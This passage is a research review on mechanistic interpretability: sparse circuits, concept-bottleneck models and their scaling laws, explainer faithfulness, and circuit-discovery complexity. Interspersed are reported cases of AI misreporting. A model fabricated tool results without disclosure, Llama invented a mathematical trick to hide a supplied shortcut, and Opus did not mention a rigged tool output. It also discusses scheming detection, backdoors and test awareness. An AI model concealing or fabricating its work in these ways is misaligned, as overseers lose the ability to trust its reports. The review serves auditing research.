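In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train new models a downside of his approach, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. He aims to understand neural networks completely, from the bottom up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that understanding a model's mechanism can settle questions that observing its behaviour can't, such as whether the model is scheming. He compares this to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, instead of printing a program's values a few at a time. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

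Gao believes researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They could replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to its circuits, and see how much performance remains. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to start with less strict tests. He hopes better metrics will lead to an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, from which researchers could learn how to build one at the level of GPT-2.

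This approach may never extend to the most capable models. Gao and colleagues say their current method cannot fully interpret frontier models or produce interpretable ones. They hope instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, or to use bridges to study a dense model on a narrow subject such as deception. Commenting on Gao's 2025 announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

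A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If researchers settle for less, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Another commenter argues that deeper understanding may be harder to evade. Using an interpretability signal to improve a model rewards the model for hiding whatever the signal detects, while researchers who understand the cause of a problem can fix that cause.

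AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. Gao and colleagues accept that some complex abilities may have no simple description. They hope that the same small mechanisms recur in models of every size, so that understanding one model makes the next easier to understand. The bracket-counting failure is some evidence for this because it also occurred in dense models, but it is only one example, and the models were small.

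### Predictions built from labelled concepts

Guide Labs explains less of the model but gives up less capability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It learns to fill in masked tokens and can write several at a time. The team also tested the approach on ordinary models that predict the next token.

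They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. Between the transformer's last layer and its output, they added a module that expresses the final activation as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a sum of directions for labelled concepts, û is a sum of directions for concepts that the model discovers in training, and ε is the remainder. The output step is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. For example, the score for "goal" is 5 if k̂ contributes 3, û contributes 1.5 and ε contributes 0.5. Researchers can divide k̂'s contribution among individual concepts, such as 2 from football and 1 from news reports.

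Training rewards the model for predicting text and detecting the labelled concepts. It also penalises a large remainder and any overlap between the labelled and discovered parts. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In their experiments, the module raised the prediction loss slightly, and the increase did not grow with scale.

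### Scaling laws for four metrics

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how four metrics change as these models grow.

| Metric | What it measures | Does training reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting labelled concepts in new text | Yes |
| Independence loss | Overlap between the labelled and discovered parts | Yes |
| Concept contribution | Share of a token's score that comes from k̂ and û | Indirectly |
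| Known concept alignment | How well the words that a concept promotes fit its label, as rated by a language model | No |

All four improved with more training compute. The company fitted each metric m to

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^−α + A_D D^−β)

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value that the metric approaches with scale. The other symbols are fitted constants. These formulas accounted for 62 to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49 to 75% for formulas that used only total compute. Larger models were mainly better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate, while more data mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels. Forecasts from smaller models were close to Steerling-8B's results on three metrics and too pessimistic about its independence loss.

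None of the four metrics tests whether an explanation matches the steps the model took to reach its answer. The division of a token's score is exact, so it is faithful to the output step. But it does not explain why the transformer layers activated those concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. The concept's contribution to the score would be correct, but its label would mislead people about the reason for it. It could still be active on the right texts and promote words about sport, and so do well on both concept loss and alignment.

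Concept contribution counts labelled and discovered concepts together, so it doesn't show how much the labelled ones contribute. In the "goal" example, it is (3 + 1.5)/5, or 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if the labelled concepts contributed only 0.5 and the discovered ones 4, although most of the score would then come from concepts outside the labelled library. In an online discussion of *Steerling-8B*, a commenter worried that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The labelled concepts do enter every score, but a high concept contribution doesn't show that they matter much.

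The improvement with scale is also partly expected, because larger models usually do better on the tasks they train on. Alignment is stronger evidence, since training does not reward it directly. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it sells this approach, which its chief executive promotes in Adebayo (2024), *Interpretable Intelligence*. Its own team also labelled the data, chose the metrics and fitted the laws.

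### Does scale make ordinary models easier to interpret?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses to 767 units in nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger datasets improved interpretability. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest ones seemed harder.

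Work on ordinary language models gives little reason to expect otherwise. OpenAI's automated descriptions of neurons scored worse on larger models, and larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. The gains that Gao and colleagues and Guide Labs report come from models trained with a constraint. Guide Labs' metrics can be calculated only for models with a concept module, so its results don't contradict the vision study.

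Whether such constraints remain practical depends on the design. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) replaces learned dictionaries with a fixed rule, which avoids the memory needed for a dictionary at every layer. It reports only a modest tradeoff for interpretability, but at the scale of GPT-2.

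## Why cheaper explanations lose faithfulness, and where they do not

Building a more interpretable model doesn't help explain one that already exists. For existing models, methods that need less labour and compute have mostly given less faithful explanations. There are at least five possible causes: researchers use approximations to save time, they describe large computations in a few words, they train explainers on a substitute for faithfulness, the explainers can add their own inferences, and checking an explanation can still take a lot of labour and compute even when producing it takes little.

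### Approximations made for speed

Attribution patching is easy to check because exact patching gives the value it estimates. The estimate can miss a ReLU unit that matters, and such errors can make a whole circuit unfaithful. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, found in preliminary tests that edge attribution patching and similar shortcuts did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. The researchers therefore used exact patching, which avoids the approximation error. To save compute, they searched only the attention heads and kept every multilayer perceptron in the circuit, so the circuit can't show which perceptrons matter.

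An approximation can be made more accurate without much more compute. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for tracing a model's output back through its layers. Its results agree better with exact patching than those of attribution patching do, and it still takes little compute.

Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates. Suppose attribution patching gives estimates for 1,000 components, and exact patching of 50 shows that estimates in late layers are usually half the true value. Doubling the other late-layer estimates would probably improve them, and would take 50 exact measurements instead of the 1,000 that a full search needs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes one such method, Guided-AP, which learns systematic errors from exact measurements.

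*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether such corrections still help after counting the compute for collecting the measurements, fitting the correction and verifying it. It also warns that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. Exact measurements of single components don't guarantee one either, so approximation explains only part of the loss of faithfulness.

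### Short explanations of large computations

A computation with many steps takes many claims to describe, and each added claim makes it less likely that the whole explanation is right. If an explanation has 20 steps, each independently right 95% of the time, all 20 are right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To get all 20 right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. At the same 95% accuracy per step, a five-step explanation would be entirely right 77% of the time, but it would have to skip or merge most of the 20 steps.

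Real steps are seldom independent. If the same faulty dictionary feature causes every error, the steps fail on the same inputs, and the whole chain can be right 95% of the time. But if each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the failures cover all inputs, and the chain is never entirely right. If researchers know only that each step is right 95% of the time, the whole chain could be right anywhere from 0 to 95% of the time, so they need to test the whole chain as well as each step.

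Short explanations can be faithful. Five frequencies account for nearly everything the modular-addition network does. In Chinchilla, by contrast, Lieberum and colleagues found that simpler pseudocode matched the attention heads less well. The difference probably lies in the computations themselves. A better method can find a short, faithful explanation only if the computation has one.

### Training on a proxy

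Researchers cannot yet reward an explainer directly for being faithful, so they reward something they can measure. For natural language autoencoders (NLAs), they measure how well an activation can be reconstructed from its description. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. They compare these descriptions to the written reasoning of language models, which people often treat as a report of how the model reached its answer, although training only taught the model to produce the reasoning and the answer together.

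According to Denamganaï, descriptions from Chalnev's version of the method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the verbaliser did. Identifying an activation also takes little information, since ten correct yes-or-no facts can single out one of 1,024 candidates if each fact rules out half of those remaining. A description could identify its activation with those ten facts and still contain several inventions, much as NLA descriptions mix useful information with false details.

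Text prediction is meant to prepare a model to answer questions, but too much of it can also make the model worse at answering them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce the text before an activation, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. In one test, the copies trained on two or three million text-prediction examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

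A measure closer to what auditors care about may be too noisy to use. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing this. They then searched the NLA's descriptions for signs that Qwen represented the result as false, such as "mock license records". The results varied so much with the random seed that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

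### Explainers that draw their own conclusions

An explainer that can understand a conversation can also work out things that the target model did not. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th. Llama could not answer unless the user's message included a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. Their concept decoder and a LatentQA explainer revealed the shortcut much more often than Llama did, although the decoder did best without its bottleneck.

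The explainers' descriptions of Llama's behaviour were right, but they may have been correct guesses. The explainers received activations only from the user's message, before Llama had answered, so they could have recovered the hint and predicted that Llama would use it. One LatentQA reply included the prime number and identified it as part of the question. A better test would put wrong hints in easy questions and check whether the explainer still reports a shortcut when Llama doesn't use the hint.

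In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans, to Llama's activations. The user's message was only "Hi.", so the explainers could not infer the concept from the text. The concept decoder named directly relevant concepts much more often than the LatentQA explainer or Llama itself did. It must have obtained them from the activations, though a strong artificial signal is probably easier to read than a belief the model formed on its own.

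Limiting what the explainer receives may reduce this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think an NLA is less able to make new inferences than a target model answering a follow-up question, because the NLA receives one activation while the target can reread the whole conversation. By the same reasoning, giving an oracle 50 activations may make it more accurate partly because it has more information to draw inferences from.

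An oracle can also get clues from the question it is asked. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. When one oracle was asked about the assistant's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated reason about memorable brand names. An NLA also makes things up, but it has no question to base a guess on.

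### Checks that stay expensive

Suppose an explanation takes one second of computing and a proper check takes an expert 30 minutes. Checking 10,000 explanations would take 5,000 hours, so a team might check 100 at random, which takes 50 hours. If 10 of those are wrong, the team can estimate that about 1,000 of the 10,000 are wrong, but it doesn't know which of the unchecked ones are wrong.

Automated graders save labour but need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 NLA descriptions by hand to check the language model that looked for signs of test awareness, and found 97% agreement. But a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its 50 descriptions. If the grader falsely flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions, independently of one another, it would wrongly count 78% of ordinary transcripts as aware.

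Only 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts counted as aware, so false alarms there must be far rarer than 3%. This comparison is more informative about false alarms than the hand-graded sample, and it needed no extra expert labour for each transcript. Some checks can therefore require less labour, as the explanations do. But ordinary transcripts can't show how often the NLA omits a suspicion the model has.

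### The complexity of finding circuits

Some of the computation that explanations require may be unavoidable in general. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard different questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons are to answer. A question is tractable if an algorithm can always answer it in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the network, such as its square. For NP-hard questions, nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

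| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of limited size reproduce the network's output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Can a circuit of limited size reproduce the output on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, thought to be harder still |
| Can removing or patching a limited number of neurons change the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there a limited set of neurons that overlaps with every working circuit? | NP-hard |
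| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs but not on another? | Tractable |
| Which circuit works on one input and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Tractable |

The hard questions remain intractable even when the network is restricted to a few layers. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest possible size does not help either, because Adolfi and colleagues found that these problems remain intractable under all five kinds of approximation they considered.

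The last row describes a quasi-minimal circuit. A simple way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This restores the circuit and shows that the neuron is essential to it. The search takes at most one run per neuron, but many of the other remaining neurons may be unnecessary. ACDC, the automated search described earlier, removes parts in a similar way. Adolfi and colleagues think it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why its circuits can look good but contain superfluous parts or fail on other inputs.

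A circuit that works on every prompt in a dataset may fail on other inputs, and finding one that works on all inputs is harder, as the gap between the first two rows shows. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit passes tests on one dataset but misrepresents how the model behaves on other inputs.

Narrower questions can still be practical to answer. Testing whether a behaviour on one input survives the removal of any combination of ten suspect neurons takes at most 1,024 runs. With 30 neurons, it could take more than a billion. The work depends mainly on the number of suspect neurons, so a good guess about where to look can make the test feasible even in a large network.

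Trained networks may be easier to explain than the worst case. The proofs mostly work by translating known hard problems into questions about networks, and training may rarely produce the kind of network that results from these translations. A trained network might also have many redundant circuits, which would make a working one easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility in principle but think the evidence so far is against it.

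There are other reasons why finding circuits may be easier in practice than their results suggest. The results apply to circuits whose output matches the network's exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a circuit that recovers most of the behaviour. The NP-complete questions can also be translated into logical satisfiability problems, which existing software often handles well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* found circuits with guarantees in vision models, so strong results are possible for some networks, however hard the worst case is.

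### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

A trade-off can exist at a given time and still improve with better methods. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) plots the number of edges in a circuit against the gap between its performance and the full model's. Researchers can reduce the gap by keeping more edges, which moves them along the curve, or by using a search method that finds a smaller gap with the same number of edges, which shifts the curve. The study makes separate plots for different ways of replacing the components outside the circuit. A curve that looks better under a different replacement rule may reflect a change in the test rather than a better circuit.

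The same distinction applies to compute. Running integrated gradients with more steps moves along the frontier, because the closer estimate takes more compute. Relevance patching shifts the frontier, because it improves the estimates with about the same compute. It does this by bringing them closer to the results of exact patching, so it doesn't correct mistakes that exact patching makes.

More training data can also improve an explainer without increasing the compute needed to produce each answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the concept decoder recognised the most complicated jailbreak only after about 72 million tokens of training. Activation oracles also improved with more data. If the additional training took 30 GPU-hours and the explainer then answered a million questions, the training would add about 0.1 seconds of GPU time per answer.

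These gains are mostly in accuracy, which an explainer can also improve by guessing better. Some gains also stop early, as they did for the concept decoder's interpretability scores. So the gains show that more data shifts the frontier for faithfulness only if the tests can distinguish reading the model's internal states from guessing. The tests with injected concepts come closest to doing this, and the decoder also improved on them with more data.

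The explanations that take the most work are also less faithful than that effort might suggest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit researchers find depends on how they divide up the model, which parts they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness. Careful manual analysis has also produced mistakes, such as the early account of the GPT-2 heads that suppress repeated words. If a week of manual work also produces a wrong explanation, replacing it with a method that takes a minute sacrifices less faithfulness.

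Linear probes are a different kind of exception. Anthropic points out that they take almost no compute to run and are hard to read too much into, but that each probe answers only one question. This narrow scope is why they take so little compute and are often faithful, but it also makes covering many properties laborious. If each probe needs 1,000 labelled examples and each label takes ten seconds, one probe requires almost three hours of labour, and probes for 1,000 properties require about 2,800 hours. Probes may also miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

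### The misreported tool call

Researchers can also combine a method that takes little work with one that takes more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic also tried activation oracles and SAE features. In the case described earlier, Opus gave the right answer to a sum, 491, without mentioning that a rigged tool had returned 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but instructed Opus to report results accurately. Opus might have misread the output, distrusted it or deliberately misled the user.

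1. **A hypothesis from the NLA.** The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer.
2. **A prediction.** If the hypothesis was right, Opus should have represented its own answer while reading the problem, before the tool returned anything. That answer should also have influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.
3. **A test with an attribution graph.** The graph supported both predictions, with features for numbers ending in 91 already active in the original problem, though it showed that Opus also drew on the tool's result to some extent.

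The graph could have contradicted the hypothesis, for instance by showing no sign of 491 until after the tool call, so it is evidence that Opus calculated the answer early and relied on it. A stronger test would be to suppress the features for 91 while Opus reads the problem and check whether it then reports 492.

The researchers also concluded that Opus had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive, but the graph did not test this. They based it on where the NLA mentioned deception, and the NLA would have produced the same pattern if it had missed an earlier plan.

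Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose this division of labour as a general workflow. Its value depends on how well the second method separates true hypotheses from false ones. Suppose an NLA produces 100 hypotheses, of which 30 are true, and attribution graphs support 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The graphs then support 24 true and 14 false hypotheses, so 63% of the supported hypotheses are true, compared with 30% of the original set. If the two methods tend to make the same mistakes and the graphs support half of the false hypotheses, only 41% of the supported hypotheses are true.

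### Problems that the cheap method never suggests

A second method used to check hypotheses can rule out false ones, but it can't find problems the first method missed. For example, if an NLA's explanations point to 60% of a model's real problems and the graphs confirm 80% of those, the auditors find 48% of the problems. If the graphs confirmed all those the NLA pointed to, the auditors would still find only 60%.

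NLAs can miss clear cases. In the blackmail test, the descriptions did not mention Opus's written suspicion, even for tokens right next to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

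Someone also needs a reason to start the workflow. If the tool had worked, Opus would presumably still have reported 491, and nobody would have had a reason to check whether it used the tool's result.

People can supply some of the missing hypotheses. In another case from the audit, Opus kept giving the answer 48 although its written calculations came to 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and used the NLA to investigate. Auditors can also apply the more resource-intensive method to transcripts chosen at random. If it finds no hidden problem in 100 of them, and would have found any that were there, auditors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all transcripts contain one. But in a million conversations, a rate just below 3% would still mean almost 30,000 with an undetected problem.
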